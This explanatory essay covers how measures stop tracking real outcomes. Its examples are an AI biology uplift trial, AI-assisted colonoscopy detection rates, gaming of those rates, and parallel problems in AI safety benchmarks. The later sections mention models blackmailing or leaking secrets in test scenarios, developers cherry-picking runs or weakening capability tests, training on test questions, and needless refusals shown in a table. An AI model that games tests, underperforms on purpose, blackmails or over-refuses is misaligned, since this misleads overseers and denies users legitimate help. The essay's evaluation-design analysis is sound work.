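A trial in biology tested whether a model's written knowledge helps people carry out practical work. Earlier results from written and computer-based tests had been alarming. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

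In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then studied 153 novices working in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

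*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes forecasts that 77 people made before the results were known. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
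| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people without AI and four with it completed all three tasks, so the trial found no significant advantage from using AI. But with so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest AI did help somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the written tasks was 2.63 to 6.87. The two intervals measure different things, but a regulator who assumed the written advantage would carry over to the laboratory would probably have overestimated how much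 AI helped there.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, cannot recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. For example, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences. Some participants also used few of the models' capabilities, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

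The trial is still a proxy for the real danger. It gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and it tested models from mid-2025, so its results don't measure how much newer ones help. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Nobody can check this estimated link between laboratory success and outbreak risk against recorded outcomes.

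One of this trial's investigators, writing for METR, reports that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, the investigator proposes using benchmarks for each release and checking them with trials, about twice a year. Trials don't necessarily cost more than benchmarks, since this one cost $1.9 million and one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million. But the proposal works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a trial finds a danger, which rules out models with published weights.

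## Check the measure again when technology changes

A measure can stop predicting the true outcome when people start to produce it in a different way, which is called decoupling. The estimate that each extra point of adenoma detection rate (ADR) goes with 3% fewer cancers comes from doctors who searched the screen without AI help. Many doctors now use computer-aided detection (CADe), AI software that analyses the video during a colonoscopy and marks anything that looks like a growth. The software usually raises the ADR, but nobody yet knows whether each added point still goes with 3% fewer cancers.

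### Why a point of ADR may be worth less

A doctor can miss an adenoma because it never appears on the screen, for example if it sits behind a fold, or because the doctor doesn't notice it when it does appear. Careful inspection reduces both kinds of miss, but the software can only mark what the camera sees. In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) argue that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. The extra adenomas found with the software are mostly tiny ones that were already in view, and the value of finding those is unclear.

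Suppose two doctors each examine 1,000 patients a year and have an ADR of 30%. One learns to look behind folds and finds adenomas in 60 more patients, 15 of whom would otherwise have developed cancer. The other switches on the software and also finds adenomas in 60 more patients, but only 3 of them would have developed cancer. Both doctors now have an ADR of 36% and pass the US minimum of 35% without cheating, although the first doctor's change prevented five times as many cancers.

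### What the software does to detection

Randomised trials show a clear rise in the ADR. The 2026 editorial *Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colonoscopy and Colorectal Cancer Prevention* puts the pooled increase at about 24% in relative terms, so a doctor with an ADR of 30% would reach about 37%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients, estimated increases of 15%, 18% and 26% for the three products with the best evidence.

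The gain is smaller for the growths that matter most. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* gives these results from a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people:

| | Without software | With software | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found (ADR) | 36.7% | 44.7% | +22% |
| Adenomas missed | 35.3% | 16.1% | −54% |
| Patients with an advanced growth found | 11.5% | 12.7% | +10% |

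Doctors rarely miss large growths, so any improvement in detection should add mostly small ones, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. In the Rockford practice described earlier, the slower doctors found growths in 2.4 times as many patients as the quicker ones and advanced growths in 2.5 times as many. Both rates were therefore higher by about the same factor, whereas with the software the advanced rate rises about half as much as the ADR. Rockford had only twelve doctors, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

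*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested the software where doctors were already finding many adenomas. The trial randomised 1,457 adults at four Taiwanese hospitals and analysed 1,356. The adenoma detection rate was 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference of 5.2 percentage points that narrowly missed statistical significance (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 10.5). With the software, doctors found more adenomas of 5 millimetres or less (an average of 0.91 per patient, against 0.75), but the number of advanced adenomas was similar (0.26 against 0.24). Detection of serrated lesions did not improve.

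The extra growths also changed patients' follow-up. Under US guidelines, 10.4% of the software group would return in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the others. Those additional check-ups might prevent some cancers, which would make it harder to tell what the first examination had achieved.

Results from routine practice are more mixed. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which installed devices at 42 randomly selected facilities. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at those facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without devices, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points relative to the facilities without devices.

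The study also looked at doctors who had scored below 40%. At the facilities with devices, 55% of them reached 40% or more, compared with 20% at the control sites. Some low scorers improve by chance or for other reasons, as they did at the control sites, but the difference between the sites means that many doctors moved into a better band after the software arrived. An inspector using the old bands would no longer pick them out.

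A trial in routine practice at Stanford found no improvement. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed the 24 participating doctors to find out why. Distrust does not seem to explain the result, since more than 80% were enthusiastic about AI both before and after using it. Before they learned the result, 38% of those who responded thought the software had improved their detection. Afterwards, 62% agreed that it might not have found many growths they would otherwise have missed. Some pointed out that Stanford's average ADR was already high.

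Watkins and colleagues add that doctors in the more favourable trials knew when they were using the software, and that many of them also co-wrote the papers. That could explain part of the gap between trials and ordinary clinics, but is unlikely to explain all of it, given the Veterans study.

### A forecast that nobody has confirmed

The obvious way to estimate the benefit is to apply the old 3% figure to the Veterans' net gain:

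0.97^4.9 = 0.86

This predicts about 14% fewer post-colonoscopy cancers. At the rate in the later American registry study, 2.6 per 10,000 person-years, the software would prevent one cancer for about every 2,800 patients followed for ten years. The reduction would be 7% if a point gained with software lowers cancer risk only half as much as a point gained by careful inspection, and zero if the extra adenomas would never have caused cancer.

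Even a real benefit might take a long time to appear. In the model of tumour growth cited earlier, the tiniest adenomas take an average of 26 years to become cancer, and a later colonoscopy would remove many of them before then.

No study has yet followed enough patients to test the forecast. US regulators approved the first such device only in 2021. The Veterans study did not examine cancer, and its facilities that installed devices performed 35,399 colonoscopies afterward. At 2.6 cancers per 10,000 person-years, those patients would have about 28 cancers in three years without the software and 24 with it if the forecast is right, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial would need about 1,400 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14% reduction.

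*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* identifies large studies as the way to find out whether AI software reduces cancers and deaths. One is ACCEPT, a European project that randomly assigns screening patients to examinations with or without the software. Until such studies report results, the only evidence available is early signs, which conflict.

The most encouraging sign comes from *Surveillance findings in high-risk patients after baseline computer-assisted detection colonoscopy* (Lui, Ko and colleagues, 2025), a Hong Kong study of patients who had high-risk growths removed and returned for a check-up about 28 months later. Doctors found advanced adenomas in 11.1% of those whose first examination had used the software and 24.1% of those whose first examination had not. The software may have prevented some advanced adenomas by helping doctors remove growths while they were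 small.

But the groups had only 54 and 108 patients, and the 11.1% represents six people. The matching is also a problem, because Lui and colleagues compared patients who had similar numbers of growths found at the first examination, about three adenomas each. At the miss rates in the table above, three adenomas found with the software would mean about 3.6 in total, while three found without it would mean about 4.6. The software group may therefore have been less prone to growths already, which would reduce the number at the second examination even if removing the extra growths found by the software did no good.

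### Fewer cancers found in Japan

In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors' detection changed over three years. They installed the software in half of one hospital's examination rooms and compared two matched groups of 2,356 patients. Henry and East see a warning in the results, because doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres or larger, and more cancers, in the rooms without the software. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths, so that they overlook serious ones.

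Okumura's team disagrees in *Reply to Henry and East*, which confirms that high-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, made up 3.0% with the software and 4.6% without, and cancers 0.7% and 1.8%. But there were only 16 cancers in one group and 31 in the other, and they averaged about 2 centimetres across, a size doctors would rarely need software to see. The team thinks it more likely that the two groups differed in some way the matching did not capture. Overall detection of advanced growths was similar, at 4.1% with the software and 4.7% without.

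The published percentages also do not fit the counts. The reply gives 72 high-grade adenomas with the software and 79 without, which would be 3.1% and 3.4% of 2,356 patients. The percentages would fit if they were shares of all growths found (about 2,400 with the software and 1,720 without). Finding more tiny growths would then lower the percentages even if doctors found just as many dangerous ones.

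The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. With groups of equal size, chance would produce a gap as large as 16 against 31 about one time in 25. Still, the randomised trials found a slightly higher number of advanced growths with the software, and they are better evidence than a comparison of rooms. Henry and East have good reason to say that the benefit is unproven, but the evidence that the software makes doctors miss cancers is weak. Okumura's team agrees that the software's effect on later cancers remains unclear.

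### The study that reported 47% fewer cancers

A large American analysis seems to settle the question in the software's favour. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* reports that Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues used electronic records of more than 3 million patients to compare colonoscopies from 2015–2019, before the software was common, with those from 2022–2025. Between 6 and 36 months after the examination, 0.21% of the earlier patients and 0.11% of the later ones were diagnosed with bowel cancer, a fall of 47%.

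The study compares two periods, not users of the software with non-users. Many patients in the later group presumably had a colonoscopy without it. Butt noted that quality programmes, awareness of ADR targets and follow-up guidelines had also changed, and said the link in time does not establish causation.

Incomplete follow-up is a bigger problem. A patient examined in 2016 could complete the full 36 months, but one examined in late 2025 could not have done so before the study was presented in May 2026. If the later colonoscopies were spread evenly over the four years and the records ended in December 2025, those patients would have been observed for an average of only 17 of the 30 months in which a cancer counted. If the risk of cancer were constant, the shorter follow-up alone would reduce recorded cancers by 44%.

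HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) gives the result as a risk ratio, which divides the share of patients with cancer in one group by the share in the other and does not by itself correct for shorter follow-up. Restricting the analysis to patients with a full 36 months of follow-up would have fixed this, but would also have made the later group much smaller. The long-term comparison had about as many patients as the 30-day one, which suggests the analysis was not restricted this way.

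The detection rates are implausible too. The records show adenomas in 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones, while the Veterans facilities found them in about half of patients. The database must have missed nearly all adenomas, so the doubling may only mean that clinics recorded them more often. A 47% reduction is also far more than the software should achieve, because at 3% per point of ADR it would take a gain of 21 points, and the gain in the meta-analysis was 8. This study is therefore very weak evidence that the software prevents cancer.

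### Doctors who become used to the software

The software might also change how doctors perform when it is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) in unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

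Examinations with the software in the second period had an ADR of 25.3%. The software seemed to add about 3 points compared with unaided examinations in the same period, but detection was about 3 points lower than at the same centres before they had it. The latter difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the software's benefit because doctors in the control group perform worse after exposure to it.

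That does not seem to have happened in Taiwan, where the ADR in the control group was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second. It also can't explain the Veterans result, since the control facilities there had no devices.

There are several other possible explanations for the Polish drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they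 did not know why 37% of the patients were examined. The two centres with the highest initial ADRs also had the largest falls, as would happen if their initial rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

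| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The odds ratio for experienced doctors was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. Both results could still be right, because the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors stopped noticing. Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors who started with high ADRs kept up their unaided performance.

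*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The Polish investigators described their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to critics. Their finding is a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it is too weak to support telling clinics to remove the software.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel lining, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. Suppose a doctor has an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 37% with the software and 27% without it, and uses it for 80% of patients. The combined rate is 35%, which just meets the US minimum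 even though the doctor's rate without the software is well below it.

### AI safety scores that follow general ability

AI developers face a similar problem when a safety score rises because models have become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this was. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put them on a common scale. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they calculated

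capability correlation = rank correlation across models (capability score, safety score)

A correlation near 100% means that the most capable models also get the best safety scores, while a negative one means they get the worst. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark above that level is hard to distinguish from another ability test.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
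|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The scoring formula can matter as much as what is being measured. Ren and colleagues compared two ways to grade whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with the model's accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for root mean squared calibration error. A developer who reported the Brier score could present a more accurate model as one that was better at recognising its own limits.

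A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If the harm comes from ignorance, as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a more capable model may really be safer. A high correlation is a problem when the harm depends on how a model tends to behave or on what people use it for. A model that knows more can recognise the ethical answer on a test without acting on it, and it can be more useful to a criminal. Scores then improve with each release while the danger stays the same or grows. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark predicts harm, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

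*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. On benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, models' rankings tracked their rankings on ability tests more closely than their rankings on other benchmarks with the same label. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

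Desai and colleagues' clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. They note that this accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

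The link with capability can also change as new models arrive. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those that scored higher on tests of knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. With 19 more models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to 0.78, so the change could be due to chance.

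Such relationships are especially unreliable in small samples. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They advise developers to recheck these relationships as the set of models changes. A developer would learn very little from comparing only its last few releases.

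### When to repeat the check

Developers should validate a measure again when the grading changes, when a model becomes much more capable, or when a change in training, safeguards or users alters how a score comes about. They can't repeat a study of delayed harm after every release, but they can make a quick comparison first.

| What changed | Example | Quick comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer rewards answers that resemble those in the test | Test scores against behaviour in real use |
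| Safeguards | A new filter blocks some requests before the model answers | Results with the filter on and off |
| Users | A programming tool becomes popular with teenagers | Early signs of harm in old and new users at the same score |
| Grading | A new AI judge replaces the old one | Both judges and a human on the same answers |
| General ability | A much stronger model replaces the old one | The gain in the safety score against the gain expected from ability alone |

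Safeguards are the closest parallel to detection software. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter stops 80% of the rest, so 2% get through. In the next version, the model refuses only 80%, but a better filter stops 90% of the rest, so the overall score is still 2%. But if a customer runs the model without the filter, harmful requests now succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%. The developer would notice only if it had recorded results both with and without the filter.

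The quick comparison should include a measure closer to the harm than the score is. In colonoscopy, that measure is the detection of advanced adenomas, which rose by 10% while the adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose by 22%. If the closer measure rises as much as the score, it is reasonable to keep using the old link between score and harm for now. If it rises less, as it did here, the old link probably overstates the benefit.

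A clinic or developer can also convert new scores back to the old scale. If the software raises the ADR by 24%, a doctor who scores 37% with it would have scored about 30% without it. Until the cancer data arrive, the cautious choice is to use the 30% to estimate the risk to that doctor's patients. The conversion needs current results with and without the software, so the clinic has to keep examining some randomly chosen patients without it. An AI developer can do the same more easily by running the old and new versions of a test on the same models.

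## Find and close the ways of gaming the measure

Detection software can weaken the link between the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and cancer without anyone meaning to deceive. Doctors can also weaken it by gaming the measure, which means raising their ADR without examining patients any better. The rules for calculating the ADR allow this in several ways.

There is some evidence that doctors use these loopholes, but it is limited. It consists mainly of one expert who gamed his own figures as a test, a handful of doctors whose results fit a suspicious pattern, 19 interviews in England, and a few small studies of how doctors work when they think nobody is watching. None of it shows how common gaming is or how many points it adds to a typical ADR. The loopholes are still worth closing, because most of the fixes need few resources and AI developers have similar loopholes.

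### Choosing the label after seeing the result

Until recently, the official US measure counted only screening examinations, and doctors often had some choice about which examinations to classify as screening. If a 55-year-old was due for screening and had also noticed some bleeding, the doctor could record either screening or symptoms as the reason for the examination. Rex calls it "indication gaming" when the doctor makes that choice after the examination, knowing whether there was an adenoma.

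Suppose a doctor examines 300 people, of whom 200 are plainly screening patients and 100 could be recorded as either "screening" or "symptoms". The doctor finds an adenoma in 30% of each group. If all 300 count as screening, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is 90 out of 300, or 30%. If the doctor records the 70 clean examinations in the second group as "symptoms" and the other 30 as "screening", the ADR becomes 90 out of 230, or 39%.

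One expert colonoscopist tested how far he could inflate his own adenoma detection rate (ADR). When patients had two reasons for the examination, he chose which one to record afterwards, and this raised his apparent screening ADR from 48.4% to 55.1%. Excluding about one in eight examinations, all without adenomas, would be enough to produce that rise. If he had gained those 6.7 points by looking more carefully, the 3% rule would predict 18% fewer cancers among his patients, but relabelling examinations prevents no cancers. The test involved a single doctor who was trying to cheat, so it shows how much relabelling can raise a score but not how many doctors do it.

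The fix is to count every examination, whatever the reason for it. This looked practical in a small comparison of 15 doctors, whose ADRs for all examinations differed from their screening ADRs by an average of 2.6 points. Only one doctor crossed the threshold as a result, from just below to just above.

A much larger study then tested whether the adenoma detection rate (ADR) still predicts cancer when it covers all colonoscopies rather than screening alone. *Time to Simplify ADR Calculation for Colonoscopy Quality Reporting* (Lee, 2023) summarises the results, which Lee helped to produce. The study covered 487 doctors in four American health systems and 1,046,916 patients whose colonoscopies had found no cancer. Patients of doctors with an ADR of 45% or more had a hazard ratio for later cancer of 0.44 when the ADR covered all examinations and 0.43 when it covered screening alone, compared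 with patients of doctors whose ADR was below 25%. Nearly all the doctors stayed in the same quarter of the rankings under both methods.

Data from New Hampshire support the same conclusion. *All Exam ADR Performs Similarly to Screening ADR* (Anderson, 2025) reports that the two versions predict later cancer about equally well. The analysis included more than 32,500 patients, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric*. All had some recorded follow-up at least six months after the examination, so they may not be typical of colonoscopy patients. That matters less when comparing two ways of scoring the same doctors.

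Counting all examinations, rather than only screening, makes a given threshold easier to pass. In the study that Lee summarises, the median adenoma detection rate was 36.3% for all examinations and 29.7% for screening. Part of that gap comes from patients with positive stool tests, whom the study included but the current US rule excludes.

It also opens a smaller loophole, because patients returning after earlier growths push the rate up. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30% of screening patients and 40% of returning ones has an overall ADR of 32% if returning patients make up a fifth of the work. If they make up three-fifths, the ADR is 36%, and the doctor passes the 35% minimum with no change in skill. A doctor could raise the share of returning patients by calling them back sooner than they need. Clinics can guard against this by publishing that share next to the ADR. A patient's status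 as returning is also much harder to change afterwards, because the earlier adenoma is already on record.

### Choosing which AI results to count

An AI developer can relabel in much the same way. Suppose a model gives 50 unsafe answers to 1,000 test prompts, a failure rate of 5%. The developer reviews the failures, decides 20 of the prompts were ambiguous, and drops them. The rate falls to 30 out of 980, or 3.1%. Some of those 20 prompts may really have been ambiguous, but nobody checked for ambiguous prompts among the 950 that got safe answers.

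Reporting only the best run is simpler still. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 200 prompts safely, its score on a single run will typically be within about 3 points of 80%. A developer who runs the test ten times and publishes the highest score will report about 84% on average. Developers can also choose the instructions the model receives before the test, whether a safety filter is on, and which benchmarks to mention.

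When a test measures a dangerous ability, the developer benefits from a low score instead of a high one. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge makes a model look safe, so the developer has a reason to keep the run short and withhold tools, or to give instructions that make the model less capable. A regulator who asked only for "the score" could therefore receive accurate numbers from the best of several safety runs and the worst of several capability runs.

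As with colonoscopy, the fix is to settle what counts before anyone knows the result. The developer would write down the exact model version, prompts, instructions, safeguards, number of runs and grounds for excluding a prompt, then report every run. Someone outside the team needs to hold that plan and see the computer logs, because readers of the published report can't tell whether the developer left out a run. For tests of dangerous abilities, the plan should also include giving the model the tools and number of attempts that a determined attacker would have.

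### Stopping once the patient counts

Only the first adenoma a doctor finds in a patient raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR). A doctor who cared only about the score could remove one adenoma and hurry through the rest of the bowel, a practice specialists call "one and done".

Suppose two doctors each examine 100 patients and find at least one adenoma in 35 of them. One searches to the end every time and removes 60 adenomas, while the other stops looking after the first and removes 35. Both have an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 35%, though the second doctor has left 25 adenomas behind. The second doctor's patients may also wait too long for their next examination, because its timing depends partly on how many adenomas the doctor reported.

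*Adenoma detection rate is necessary but insufficient* (2012) looked for this pattern among 3,318 American veterans who had screening colonoscopies between 2005 and 2009. It compared a teaching hospital with three other centres that served the same patients. The ADRs were close, at 28.8% and 25.7%, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But the teaching hospital's doctors found 23.5% more adenomas per patient and 28.7% more of the advanced ones.

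The ADR therefore understated a large difference in how thoroughly the two groups cleared the bowel. This is a weakness of the measure but poor evidence that doctors were gaming it. The investigators sorted doctors by their ADR and by how many further adenomas they found after the first. At the other centres, 42% of the doctors were low on both, and the investigators labelled them "none and done". These doctors found few adenomas at all, so the ADR alone would have identified them.

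Rex regards this study as the only clear observation of one-and-done behaviour in the ADR literature, and doubts that the ADR caused it. The doctors did not know that anyone was measuring their ADR, and American doctors are generally paid only for the first polyp they remove. NEJM Clinician also suggests that this flat fee partly explains the behaviour.

*Prevalence of 'one and done' in adenoma detection rates* (2019), a later study of 25,324 screening colonoscopies by 69 doctors in New Hampshire, found little sign of the practice. Only five doctors (7.2%) had an ADR of at least 20% but found fewer further adenomas than average, and even these five may have had an unusual run of patients. If finding the first adenoma were unrelated to finding the rest, we would expect many more doctors in this group.

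The result is reassuring, but it covers only 2009 to 2014, when the target was just 20% and most doctors could reach it honestly. A doctor at 33% who needs 35% has more reason to shift time from patients who already count toward the target to those who don't yet.

The direct fix is to count adenomas per colonoscopy, which can also distinguish between doctors faster. With 200 examinations each, comparing adenoma counts has an 89% chance of distinguishing a doctor who averages 0.50 adenomas from one who averages 0.75, while comparing their corresponding ADRs of 39% and 53% has a 78% chance. However, as described earlier, the count rewards doctors for using a separate bottle for each growth.

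There are two other obstacles. The link to cancer has been tested much less, and Anderson, Rex and colleagues (2023) noted in *Endoscopist Adenoma Per Colonoscopy Detection Rates* that few data existed on it. The right threshold is also unclear. Rex matches an average of about 0.6 to the minimum ADR, which was 25% when he wrote, but in the comparison above an average of only 0.50 corresponded to an ADR of 39%. A clinic can avoid both problems by keeping the ADR as its main measure and using the number of further adenomas to check doctors who pass.

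In AI, the equivalent of one-and-done is fixing the failure a test found and leaving similar failures unfixed. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 50 distinct situations, and a test covers five of them. The developer trains the model on those five until it handles them correctly. The test score rises from 0% to 100%, but the chatbot still gives dangerous advice in the other 45 situations. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers naturally work on the failures they know about.

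To check a fix, a tester can write new cases of the same kind after the developer has finished, without showing them to the developer. If the model passes all five old cases but only two of twenty new ones, the fix was narrow. Testers should also keep searching after the first failure and report how many distinct failures they found. A tester paid per failure could inflate this count by changing one word in a prompt and claiming a second failure. Grouping failures by their apparent cause would limit this, though it takes judgement.

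### Misrecorded comfort and harmless polyps

The best evidence of what doctors do under pressure from targets comes from interviews with them. In *Using a dark logic model to explore adverse effects* (2021), Catlow, Bhardwaj-Gosling and colleagues interviewed 19 people who performed colonoscopies at six English centres. The interviewees came from nursing, surgery and medicine and had a median of seven years' experience. The researchers were preparing for a trial of automated performance reports and wanted to know how the reports might backfire. They used a "dark logic model", which sets out the steps by which a well-meant programme could do harm.

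Participants described recording subjective measures, including patient comfort, inaccurately to reach targets they believed mattered. Some described pressing on to complete an examination even though the patient was in discomfort. They also described removing insignificant polyps, which improved their detection rates but did not benefit the patient.

These accounts are credible because people rarely invent stories that make themselves look bad. But the researchers chose participants for variety, and 19 interviews cannot show how often this happens. Removing harmless polyps raises the polyp detection rate but not the ADR, so the interviews support the decision not to adopt that cheaper measure.

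The way to prevent false reports depends on what is being reported. A machine can record the length of an examination, and video can show how far the instrument went, so the doctor doesn't have to report either. Someone other than the doctor can judge the patient's comfort, which no machine records reliably.

Padding and pressing on are harder to stop this way, because the record is accurate and the problem is what the doctor did. The fix is to pair the target with a measure of the harm that pursuing it might cause. British researchers combined the two in one indicator. A colonoscopy passes only if the doctor reaches the far end of the colon, the patient receives no more than 2 milligrams of the sedative midazolam, and a nurse rates the patient's comfort as acceptable. A doctor therefore gains nothing by hurting or heavily sedating the patient to reach the end. In a national audit of 20,085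 colonoscopies, 54.1% passed.

*Author commentary on Karlijn J. Nass et al* (2021) reports that variation in sedation practice limits the indicator's usefulness. In a hospital that sedates nearly everyone deeply, almost every examination would fail on this measure, however skilful the doctor.

A similar pair of measures can reveal padding. *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy*, a randomised trial with 627 patients in each group, found an ADR of 32.7% with an automatic quality control system and 22.6% without it. Doctors removed something that turned out not to be an adenoma, a cancer or a sessile serrated lesion from 11.8% of patients with the system and 13.7% without it. So the higher ADR did not come with more needless removals, although the gain was clear only for adenomas that were not advanced.

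### Training on the test and refusing too much

In AI, the equivalent of a false record is a test score from a model that was trained on the answers. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous collections of text that may include test questions posted online. A developer could also deliberately train on the questions, or on close imitations, which would be harder to detect.

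Testers can check whether a model has learned the published questions by writing new ones of the same type and difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% on 400 published questions and 72% on 400 new ones. Chance would typically produce a gap of less than 3 points, so either the model has learned the published questions or the new ones are harder. Testers can find out which by giving both sets to people or to a model that predates the published test. Keeping the questions private prevents the problem for a while, but each use exposes them to the company whose model is being tested, so testers have to keep replacing them.

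Needless refusals are the closest equivalent of removing harmless polyps. A developer can raise a model's refusal rate for harmful requests by making it refuse anything that resembles one. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and compare two versions of a model over 100,000 requests:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 12% |
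| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused, number | 1,998 | 11,988 |

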